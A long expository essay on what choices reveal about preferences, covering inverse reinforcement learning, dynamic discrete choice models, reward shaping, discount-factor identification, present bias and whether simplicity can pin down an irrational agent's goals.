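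A utility function this general is very hard to identify. With three drinks, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible pasts by the tenth day and about 200 trillion by the thirty-first, and she might rank the drinks differently after each of them. Her record contains only one past for each day, and no past recurs, because every order makes her history longer. Some utility function therefore always fits her record, as when each option's description includes the whole menu, but the record does not show what she would have chosen after a different past.

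An observer who knows the utility of every sequence may still be unable to judge a single record. de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, consider an observer who knows an agent's utility but not what information she received. A chief executive can invest 1 now and another 1 later in a project that returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing otherwise. She invests once and then pulls out, losing 1. Not investing would have been better whatever the conditions, but her choices make sense if she received good news at first and bad news later.

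Records from many such executives can contradict the theory. Those who pull out lose 1 and those who continue gain at most 2, so if more than two-thirds pull out, the first investment was not worthwhile on average. Choices can also reveal something about how patient a firm is. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies and earns 5 if it picks the better one and 3 otherwise. Choosing by coin toss now would earn 4 on average, while waiting to find out which is better is worth at most 5γ, where γ is the firm's discount factor. De Oliveira and Lamba conclude that a firm that waits must have a discount factor of at least 0.8, whatever information it had.

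To learn the utility function itself, the observer has to combine records. Combining different customers' records requires assuming that the customers share a utility function, but the observer needs to allow for lasting differences between them. Combining different days from one customer's record requires assuming that most of her past doesn't matter. The 19,683 possible pasts on the tenth day reduce to 3 if only her last drink counts, or to 10 if only the number of coffees so far counts.

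*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how far this reduction can go. Two histories can be merged if they lead to the same external circumstances, the agent is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after any further step is added to both histories. Haskell proves that merging all such histories gives the smallest memory from which one can still evaluate the agent's plans step by step.

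The procedure starts from known preferences, including comparisons between different pasts. For instance, a customer might prefer drinking tea from now on after a month of tea to drinking it after a month of coffee. But she can choose only what to drink next, not what she drank last month. If a month of coffee makes every future plan worse by the same amount, she will order the same drinks afterwards as she would if it had done her no harm.

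## Agents who plan ahead

A customer who orders decaf at four o'clock may like its taste, or she may want to sleep at midnight. Her order shows that she valued decaf more overall, but not how much of that value came from the taste and how much from the sleep she expected. The standard example of this problem comes from bus maintenance.

### Replacing a bus engine

In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled how the maintenance manager of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. In a simplified version of the problem, an engine is in one of two *states* each month, good or worn. ("State" now means the situation in which the agent chooses.) The manager has two *actions*, to keep the engine or replace it. The *transitions* are the probabilities of next month's state. If he keeps a good engine, it wears out by next month with probability 25%. If he keeps a worn engine,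 it stays worn. If he replaces an engine, it is good next month. The *reward* r(s, a) is his utility this month from taking action a in state s, and γ is his monthly discount factor.

The total value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is next month's state, E averages over the transitions, and V(s′) is what it is worth to him to be in that state. If he follows softmax with β = 1, the log odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q's. Suppose he replaces 10% of good engines and 50% of worn ones. Keeping a good engine is then worth ln 9, or 2.20, more to him than replacing it, while keeping and replacing a worn engine are worth the same.

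These totals don't show why he replaces worn engines more often. Worn engines may burn more fuel this month, or he may expect trouble from them in later months.

### One model with two names

Economists call models of this kind *dynamic discrete choice*. Their agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + εₜ(aₜ)),

where the ε's are independent Gumbel shocks that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. Machine-learning researchers call the task of inferring a reward from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In its maximum-entropy version, the agent maximises the expected value of

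Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(sₜ)),

where H(sₜ) is the entropy of her choice probabilities in state sₜ. These are the Gumbel and entropy models from the discussion of softmax, which Kang shows to predict the same choices. If the shocks average zero, the two agents also have the same Q's. In both models V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), and the probability of action a in state s is p(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Each field's results about what behaviour reveals therefore apply to the other.

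### The reward that behaviour can't show

Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

to the reward of every action. Suppose this raises the value of each state by Φ(s). The new Q is then

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

Every action in state s gains the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The value of the state also rises by Φ(s), as we supposed, and when γ is below 1 the equations have no other solution. Machine-learning researchers call Φ a *potential* and the change *shaping*.

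No other change to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged if the transitions and γ are known. Substituting the formula for Q into the one for p(a|s) and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = ln p(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

If two rewards produce the same probabilities, the first term is the same for both, so the rewards differ only by a shaping term, with Φ equal to the difference between their V functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any V is compatible with the same probabilities, and Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the equivalent result in economics in 2002. The engine problem has four rewards but only two replacement rates, so two numbers, one for each state, remain undetermined.

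The missing numbers can make a great difference to what the observer concludes. Take an agent with two states who can stay in her present state or move to the other. Her reward is always zero, so she tosses a coin every time. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 0 in state one and 10 in state two. The shaped rewards are:

| Action | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one | 0 − 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
| Move from one to two | 0 − 0.9 × 10 | −9 |
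| Stay in two | 10 − 0.9 × 10 | 1 |
| Move from two to one | 10 − 0.9 × 0 | 10 |

So an agent who cares about nothing behaves exactly like one who loses 9 when she enters state two, gains 1 each time she stays there and gains 10 when she leaves. The second agent could be a trader who buys a bond for 9, collects interest of 1 each period and can sell the bond for 9 after collecting the interest. At γ = 0.9, an endless stream of such interest payments starting next period is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. This equals the bond's price, so she has no reason to buy it or to avoid it.

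An agent who never made mistakes would reveal even less, namely only which action has the highest Q in each state.

### Fixing one action's reward

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is to set the reward of one action, often called the *anchor action*, in every state. Suppose the observer sets the reward for replacing an engine to 0, whether the engine is good or worn. The softmax formula gives V(s) = Q(s, replace) − ln p(replace|s). Replacing either engine gives a good one next month, so Q(s, replace) is the same in both states. If the agent replaces a worn engine with probability 0.5 and a good one with probability 0.1, a good engine is worth ln(0.5/0.1) = ln 5, or about 1.61, more than a worn one.

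The other two rewards follow if γ = 0.9. Keeping a good engine lowers the manager's expected future value by 0.9 × 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.36, and he still prefers it to replacement by 2.20, so running it must be worth 2.56 this month. Keeping a worn engine lowers his expected future value by 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.45, and he is indifferent between keeping and replacing it, so running it must be worth 1.45. In problems where the anchor action doesn't reset the state, the observer has to solve a system of linear equations for V, but the solution is still unique.

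The observer assumed the zeros for replacement, though, and can't test them using the replacement rates. Suppose the company trades in its old engines, and a good one fetches 2 units more than a worn one. The same replacement rates then imply that running a good engine is worth 1.76 more per month than running a worn one, instead of 1.11.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), observers can instead set the *average* reward in each state under any mix of actions they choose. This helps when no single action has an obvious value. Sometimes the average comes from data. In medicine, for example, past records may show how well patients in each condition did under standard care.

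### When the environment changes

A wrong normalisation does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. If the trader buys a bond and sells it one period later, she pays 9 and receives 10, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her when she buys, so the two cancel. Over any plan, the shaping terms add up to Φ of the starting state, so they can't affect a comparison between two plans that start there. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this to compare plans with ln p(a|s), the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities, in place of the true reward. Predictions of what she would do if she lost one of her actions are also unaffected, since shaping still adds the same amount to the value of each remaining action.

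Predictions can fail when the transitions change. Suppose an observer sees the bond trader's coin tosses and sets the reward for staying to 0 in both states, so the only reward that fits is zero everywhere. Her broker then starts to lose half of all purchase orders but still charges 9 for every order. The observer predicts that she will go on tossing a coin, but she tries to buy only about 2% of the time, and when she has a bond she keeps it 82% of the time because it has become hard to replace.

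Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a rule fitted under one policy may not hold under another. To forecast behaviour under new circumstances, an observer needs the actual reward, not just one that fits the choices already observed.

### Watching the agent in two environments

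The broker's failures also let the observer identify the reward. An agent with zero reward would still toss a coin after the failures and the trader doesn't, so an observer who sees behaviour in both environments can tell the two agents apart. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments with different transitions, or different discount factors, generally identifies the reward up to an added constant. Either kind of change is enough in the bond example.

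*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to state how the environments must differ. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward by the same amounts. This happens, for instance, when the agent's actions don't affect the next state. The umbrella carrier in the earlier weather-forecast example can't influence the weather, so watching her in both a dry city and a wet one won't show whether she likes rain.

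If the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the estimated reward. The observer also has to assume that the reward is the same in both environments and that the agent knows the new transitions. If the trader hasn't noticed that her orders are going missing, she will keep tossing a coin, and the observer will conclude that she doesn't care about bonds.

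### Assuming a simpler reward

With only one environment, the observer can restrict the form of the reward, commonly by assuming that it depends on the state and not on the action. The trader's rewards violate this assumption, because in state one she gets 0 for staying and −9 for moving. State-only rewards fit the coin tosses only if they give both states the same value.

Unlike an anchor, this restriction is testable. If the manager's rewards depended only on the state of the engine, replacing it would cost him nothing in itself, and he would choose only by what he expects next month. A worn engine will still be worn next month if he keeps it, and he will have a good one if he replaces it. Since he is indifferent between keeping and replacing a worn engine, the restriction implies that he doesn't mind whether an engine is worn. He should then also be indifferent about replacing good engines,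 but he replaces only 10% of them. His choices therefore rule out every state-only reward, which is expected because he has to pay for new engines.

When one state-only reward fits an agent's choices, others may fit too. Suppose there are three states, and in each of them the agent can either go to the middle state for certain or take an even chance of the top or bottom one. If she chooses between these actions by tossing a coin, she may be indifferent among the states, or she may value each state 5 more than the one below it, which gives the gamble and the sure thing the same average value. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward is identified exactly when the only values that give all actions the same average in every state are constant across states.

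This matters for *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to separate the reward from the potential by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an imitation. Kang shows that the separation succeeds when the reward depends only on the state, the transitions involve no chance, the states are suitably connected and the training reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can remain.

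A newer proposal is to prefer the simplest reward that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents who act for a fixed number of periods and whose rewards may change over time. They give a fast algorithm that finds the reward with the fewest changes and a second method that looks for a reward built from as few features as possible. A reward of zero fits the agent who tosses coins without ever changing. The trader's rewards fit only if they change in the last period, when buying must be free and anyone who holds a bond must get 10 whether she sells it or not, so the algorithm returns zero. This is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong if the agent were a trader whose bonds really were repaid on the last day.

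### When the discount factor is unknown

So far the observer has known γ. If γ is unknown too, the manager's replacement rates fit any value of it, even with the reward for replacement set to 0:

| γ | Reward for running a good engine | Reward for running a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 1.45 |

A manager who considers only the current month will replace half of his worn engines only if he strongly dislikes running them. A manager with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would replace the same share with half that dislike, because he also considers later months. If engines began to last longer, only the second manager would change his replacement rates.

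Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers usually fix the discount factor γ at a plausible value such as 0.95. Researchers can instead estimate γ by finding something that affects the future but not the present. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of American drug insurance in which people paid 25% of their costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid all further costs. Someone who looks ahead cuts back when she expects to pass that threshold, while someone who ignores the future cuts back only after passing it.

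For example, in the engine problem, suppose some good engines have a faulty seal, which makes no difference this month but raises their chance of wearing out from 25% to 75%. If the engine doesn't wear out, the fault remains. The manager replaces 20% of these engines and 10% of sound ones, so his log odds of keeping an engine are ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81 lower when the seal is faulty. If replacement costs the same in every state, the replacement rates also give the value of each state, as before. They imply that next month's expected value is 0.98 lower if he keeps a faulty engine than if he keeps a sound one. His discount factor is therefore 0.81/0.98 = 0.83.

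This calculation gives a single answer because an engine's history stops mattering once it is replaced. In other problems the values of future states depend on γ, and Abbring and Daljord show that one restriction of this kind then usually leaves a short list of possible discount factors. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, because the agent may put little weight on a large change in her future or a lot of weight on a small one.

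Observing choices over time can also help identify the discount factor, γ. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, consider a firm that repairs a machine as the end of its contract approaches. Comparing the same machine condition at two dates removes the immediate payoff of a repair, which is the same at both. This leaves γ times the change in future value, and any γ fits if that change is unknown. Adding a third date identifies γ. In Liu and Lin's example, a repair lowers the chance of wear by 20 percentage points, and a machine left alone is worn next period with probability 75% if it is worn now and 25% if it isn't.

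1. Between the second and third dates, the log odds of repairing a good machine rise by 0.305. So γ times the growth in the disadvantage of having a worn machine is 0.305/0.20 = 1.53.
2. Present wear raises the chance of future wear by 50 points, so half of this carries back to the period before. After a correction of −0.10, which comes from the repair rates, the disadvantage must have grown by 0.66 in that period.
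3. Between the first and second dates, the log odds rise by 0.106. This must equal γ × 0.20 × 0.66, so γ = 0.80.

The method assumes that payoffs and transitions stay the same over the three dates. It also needs repair rates to change, because every discount factor fits constant rates. Economic theory can sometimes supply other restrictions. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that γ can be identified without an anchor action by assuming, for example, that payoffs always rise with some variable, or that they rise at a decreasing rate.

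All these results assume that the observer knows the distribution of the noise. Abbring and Daljord report that if the observer assumes almost nothing about it, every discount factor between 0 and 1 again fits the observed choices.

### Present bias

Many people don't discount at a constant rate. In an example by the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A common model adds a *present-bias factor* b, so that payoffs one, two and three periods away have weights bγ, bγ² and bγ³. If b = 0.4 and γ is almost 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 of an apple today. When both options are at least a year away, b reduces their values equally, so the person prefers two apples, worth about 0.8, to one, worth about 0.4.

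In 2015 Hanming Fang and Yang Wang published a proof that observers can generally identify both factors from variables that affect only the future. They had more equations than unknowns and used a theorem that covers all data except a negligible set. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that every data set the model can produce belongs to that negligible set, so the result applies to none of them. Having more equations than unknowns isn't enough either. If three measurements all equal the sum of two unknown numbers, we can still work out only the sum.

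Later results are more positive, at least for agents who correctly foresee their own future bias. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that changes in choices over time can identify both factors and the utility function when the problem has a last period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that two variables that affect only the future narrow the possible pairs of b and γ to a finite number. With realistic amounts of data, however, its estimates of the product bγ are precise, but its separate estimates of b and γ are not. Today's choice depends on next period's value multiplied by bγ, so lowering b and raising γ to keep the product the same barely changes choices.

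Non-constant discounting also makes the reward harder to recover. When a softmax agent has a constant discount factor, all the rewards that fit her behaviour give the same best plan for her present environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when agents discount in other ways, their behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the best plan.

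Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for direct evidence of reversals instead, such as a willingness to pay for fewer options. A saver may lock her money away because she expects to overspend later, and a café customer may ask the barista to refuse her coffee after four o'clock. Someone with a constant discount factor and stable tastes would have no reason to make that request, since she could decide not to order the coffee when the time came.

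## When the agent's way of deciding is itself unknown

So far, the observer has always known something about how the agent decides. The café customer took the best drink she noticed, or followed softmax, or discounted the future at a constant rate. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about an agent's preferences without this knowledge.

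Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, like the bus manager's, and a *planner*. A planner is a rule that takes any reward function and gives a choice for every situation. It accounts for all the agent's good sense and all her errors. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer can already predict her every choice. The observer must still find the planner and the reward function that produced those choices.

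### Any reward fits any behaviour

Suppose the customer chooses tea whenever it is available, and otherwise chooses coffee over water. Several explanations fit these choices. The most obvious is that she likes tea best and picks her favourite. She could also like tea least and always pick the drink she likes least, or she could care only about football and order drinks without thinking.

When the planner is unknown, any reward function can fit any behaviour. Given a behaviour and a reward function, we can define a planner that returns that behaviour for every reward function, including the given one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone does not narrow down the reward function at all.

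The bond trader's reward was also ambiguous, because of potential shaping, but the observer could identify it by watching her in a second environment. A second environment doesn't help here, because a planner can return whatever the agent does there too.

This also limits how well anyone could act on the customer's behalf. Suppose a barista must serve her either tea or coffee, and the value of each to her could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The wrong drink could leave her worse off by as much as 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy can reduce it further. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, the expected loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

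### Why simplicity doesn't help

A planner that ignores what the agent wants seems far-fetched, and scientists often deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, using three pairs that fit any behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: makes the customer's actual choices, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything |
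| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually chooses, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually chooses, 0 for anything else |

Under the first pair she wants nothing. Under the second she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, and under the third everything she does is a mistake.

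Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The argument then has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for the behaviour once we add a short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour.
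2. A few short instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the three pairs, so none of them is much more complex than the behaviour.
3. The three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

For example, suppose the behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe and each conversion takes at most 50. Then every pair that fits the behaviour takes at least 9,950 bits, and the three pairs take at most 10,050.

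A similar argument applies to explanations that seem sensible. Suppose that in a plausible pair of planner and reward function, the customer wants tea and good sleep but pursues them with a few familiar biases. We can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before doing what the old planner did. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell a customer who wants tea and usually chooses well from one who hates tea and usually chooses badly.

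### Which steps are proved

All these pairs provably fit, but the claims about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the plausible pair has the one-character name "0" and all others have very long names. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for languages in which the conversions are short. They argue that any reasonable language meets this condition, since the conversions need little more than a loop over the possible actions and a minus sign. But what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

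Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any plausible pair is considerably more complex than the three in the table. They call a pair plausible if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has formalised. They point out that a plausible planner would have to quantify every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and can change when someone hears a new argument.

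This evidence is only suggestive. The effect on chocolate and wine is already part of the behaviour, so including it need not make the pair more complex than the behaviour. Disagreement may not add much complexity either, since picking one item from a list of a thousand takes only ten bits. But the main result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if a plausible pair were as simple as the other three, an observer who preferred simplicity would have no reason to choose it over them.

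Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which doesn't need to evaluate the reward function. Penalising only complex planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy ones, and penalising only complex reward functions favours the zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But an observer could still use the indifferent pair for some menus and the greedy pair for the rest.

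### A short list of biases

The observer could instead assume that the agent has one of a few known biases, and infer the bias and the goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 for biases such as short-sighted planning.

Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the customer looks ahead or considers only the present moment, or whether she cares about sleep, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. The customer then orders coffee at four o'clock and goes to bed at eleven instead of watching a film.

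| Type of customer | Chance of ordering coffee | Chance of going to bed | Probability after the coffee | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, cares about sleep | 10% | 90% | 4% | 8% |
| Looks ahead, doesn't care | 90% | 10% | 32% | 8% |
| Short-sighted, cares about sleep | 90% | 90% | 32% | 75% |
| Short-sighted, doesn't care | 90% | 10% | 32% | 8% |

The coffee alone makes it less likely that she cares about sleep. The bedtime choice reverses this, because sleep is then an immediate benefit that even a short-sighted person would take into account.

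However, the answer depends on what the list includes. A customer who looks ahead and cares about sleep, but doesn't know that coffee keeps her awake, would make the same two choices. An observer whose list omitted this possibility would try to restrain her, when she only needed to be told about coffee's effect. If the list also included planners that pursue the opposite of what the agent wants, the same choices would fit someone who hates sleep. The method is therefore only as reliable as the independent evidence for the biases on the list.

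### Tasks with known goals

A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from tasks in which the observer already knows what people want. In the experiment with sums of money written as arithmetic, for example, everyone presumably wanted the largest sum, so the experimenters could see who failed to choose it. In 2019 Rohin Shah and co-authors tried a similar approach to learning biases, starting with a flexible planner close to noisy rationality and adjusting it to fit systematic errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and his co-authors concluded that learning general biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

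The reasoning in the earlier proof shows why the observer needs some prior knowledge. Suppose the observer knows exactly how the customer behaves when she wants money and when she wants to win at chess. A planner that matches her behaviour in both cases can still do anything when she wants tea. So the observer has to assume that people make similar errors when pursuing different goals. That is plausible for slips in arithmetic, but less so for a customer who is careful with money and impulsive about cake. The observer also has to know that people really wanted the money, and can't learn this from the same choices.

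### How the agent computes

An observer could also try to derive people's errors from limits on what they can compute. A customer who takes the first acceptable drink on the board might be choosing sensibly if reading the rest is tiresome. Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention explains errors this way, but like softmax it doesn't fix the scale of utility, so the observer can't tell whether the customer finds reading hard or cares little about what she drinks.

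Armstrong and Mindermann accept that computational limits could in theory explain many biases as the best available behaviour in the environments where humans evolved. They object that working this out seems extremely difficult, and that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The second objection is weaker if the observer measures how quickly people read and calculate today, instead of asking what would have helped their ancestors.

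An observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand can lose only if Bob holds two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the two cards. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that, and human brains have no labelled variables.

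### Letting people correct themselves

People constantly judge what others want and when those others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set of them. One candidate is that a choice is a mistake if the person would take it back after seeing that it breaks a rule she accepts.

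Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The experiment had three stages:

1. People decided whether to let various rules make choices for them. Six of the rules were axioms, including contraction consistency, transitivity and independence. Six others were their opposites, such as giving someone C over A because she chose A over B and B over C. On average, about 85% of people accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted each opposite.
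2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had found to provoke violations. People who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't (30% and 24% of the time).
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

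An observer can learn something from the direction in which a person revises her choices that the original choices could not reveal. In one example, a person chooses a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10, but chooses the $10 lottery when the menu also includes a decoy, a 20% chance of $7. If she later switches to the $6 lottery on the larger menu, she ranks it higher on reflection, and the decoy had misled her.

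Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to test whether people were more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. This was clearly true only for contraction consistency and transitivity. They found no significant difference for independence, which the observer needs to measure utility with lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment on independence had also found none. In a new experiment on contraction consistency with 451 Americans, Bayle and colleagues found average correction rates of 21% for the axiom and 7% for its opposite.

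People may break independence deliberately, or they may miss their mistake because the axiom is too complicated for them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that if people consider their violations rational and deliberately persist in them, expected utility may be the wrong standard for judging their choices. Bayle and colleagues' comparison also has little power for some axioms, because so few people accepted the opposites of those axioms.

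Even when people correct themselves, the correction is more behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that would explain it. Nielsen and Rehbeck openly assume that the revised choices better express what people want, since people make them with more information. This normative assumption is reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it. The method also can't help a customer who consistently overlooks the tea, because none of her choices conflict.

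### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, an observer usually picks an approximate planner, such as softmax, and hopes that the inferred reward will be approximately right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the calculation still produces a well-defined reward when the assumed planner is wrong, but that this reward may not be the agent's own. How inaccurate the inferred reward is depends on how the assumed planner is wrong.

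Assuming the wrong inverse temperature β does little harm, since it only rescales the inferred reward, as it did the café customer's utilities. To the observer, the agent also seems to choose slightly badly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on this apparent loss that grows with the square of the error in β, so doubling the error from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound.

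Being wrong about the menu can be much worse. Suppose a customer likes hot drinks and chooses a lukewarm tea because the only alternative is iced water. An observer who thinks hot coffee or hot chocolate was available will conclude that the customer likes her drinks cool. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme cases, the observer's beliefs move strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. It also proves that some other errors about the menu neither help nor hurt on average.

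An observer can also misjudge rewards by not knowing that an agent is short-sighted. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person in a simulated grid walks to a reward near the bottom instead of one near the top. She looks at most four steps ahead, so she never considers the top one. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In the paper's simulations, assuming softmax for everyone harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did when the observer knew about them.

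Hong and colleagues ask whether assuming a nearly correct planner guarantees that the inferred reward is nearly correct. They measure the difference between two planners by their *KL divergence*, which is zero when both give every action the same probability. Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, for any data set and any assumed planner, there is a true planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one for which the inferred reward is badly wrong.

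Suppose, for example, that the customer pours her own milk and the record contains a few exact amounts, such as 21.37 ml. The true planner can make exactly these amounts much more likely than the assumed one does. They are such a tiny part of all possible amounts that the two planners remain almost identical overall, but the observer bases the whole inference on them. Hong and colleagues consider this case artificial, since a real person who often poured 21.37 ml would also often pour 21.38 ml.

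Hong and colleagues' second theorem excludes such cases by requiring the logarithm of each choice probability to be a smoothly curved function of the reward's parameters, with curvature of at least *c*. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the divergence between the planners. In their experiments, which included simulated biases and real people playing the game Lunar Lander, small divergences did not lead to large errors.

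The guarantee is weak when *c* is small, as it is for people who make few mistakes. Suppose the customer values tea and coffee equally, but takes tea 55% of the time because it comes first on the board. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 1 infers that tea is better by 0.20. Now suppose she prefers tea strongly enough that she would take it 99% of the time under softmax, but its place on the board raises this to 99.5%. The observer infers a gap of 5.29 when the true gap is 4.60. The error has grown from 0.20 to 0.70, although the divergence is less than a third as large.

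The theorem does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann either. The divergence compares what the two planners would do *given the true reward*, which the observer doesn't know. A sensible planner and its reversal are far apart by this measure, yet they behave identically when paired with opposite rewards. The theorem therefore gives an observer a reason to improve a planner that is already close to the true one, but no way to tell from behaviour whether it is close.

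An agent's beliefs about the world can also be wrong or unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour only partly identifies these beliefs. The paper therefore works out which actions remain possible in new circumstances, instead of choosing one set of beliefs.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

All this assumes that the agent has a reward or utility function apart from her behaviour, which many economists deny. On their view, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means only that she does, or would, choose tea over coffee, and a utility function is a convenient summary of such choices.

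Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this view with an example. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for a meeting. An observer can fit one ranking to both choices only by describing the options in detail, such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to options described so finely. The woman acts on simpler motives, a liking for coffee and a wish to be calm. On Thoma's account, the ranking summarises the choices, and an observer can then use it to work out these motives. Such a ranking can also summarise the choices of any consistent chooser, including rats and pigeons, whatever mental processes produce them.

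Daniel Hausman holds the opposing view, that a preference is a mental state. As Thoma describes it, someone prefers tea to coffee if she judges tea better after taking into account everything she considers relevant. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2012) compares such states to electrons, which scientists consider real even though they can't observe them directly.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives two common arguments for this side. The first, which resembles Hausman's point about attention, is that choices also depend on beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, it doesn't follow that Sam prefers wasabi. The second is that if a preference for tea is just a pattern of choosing tea, then "she chose tea because she prefers it" explains nothing.

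*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) responds to the first argument by accepting that economists must describe options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs. On that description, Sam chose something he took to be avocado. This brings in beliefs but leaves preference as a pattern of choice. The second argument seems harder to answer, especially where people care about things they can't choose. A voter chooses a ballot paper, but to predict her vote in the next election, an observer needs to know whom she wants to win. Beck adds that a mental state need not be a conscious judgement. It could be anything that plays the right causal role, and a theory of such states would be as general as Thoma's summary.

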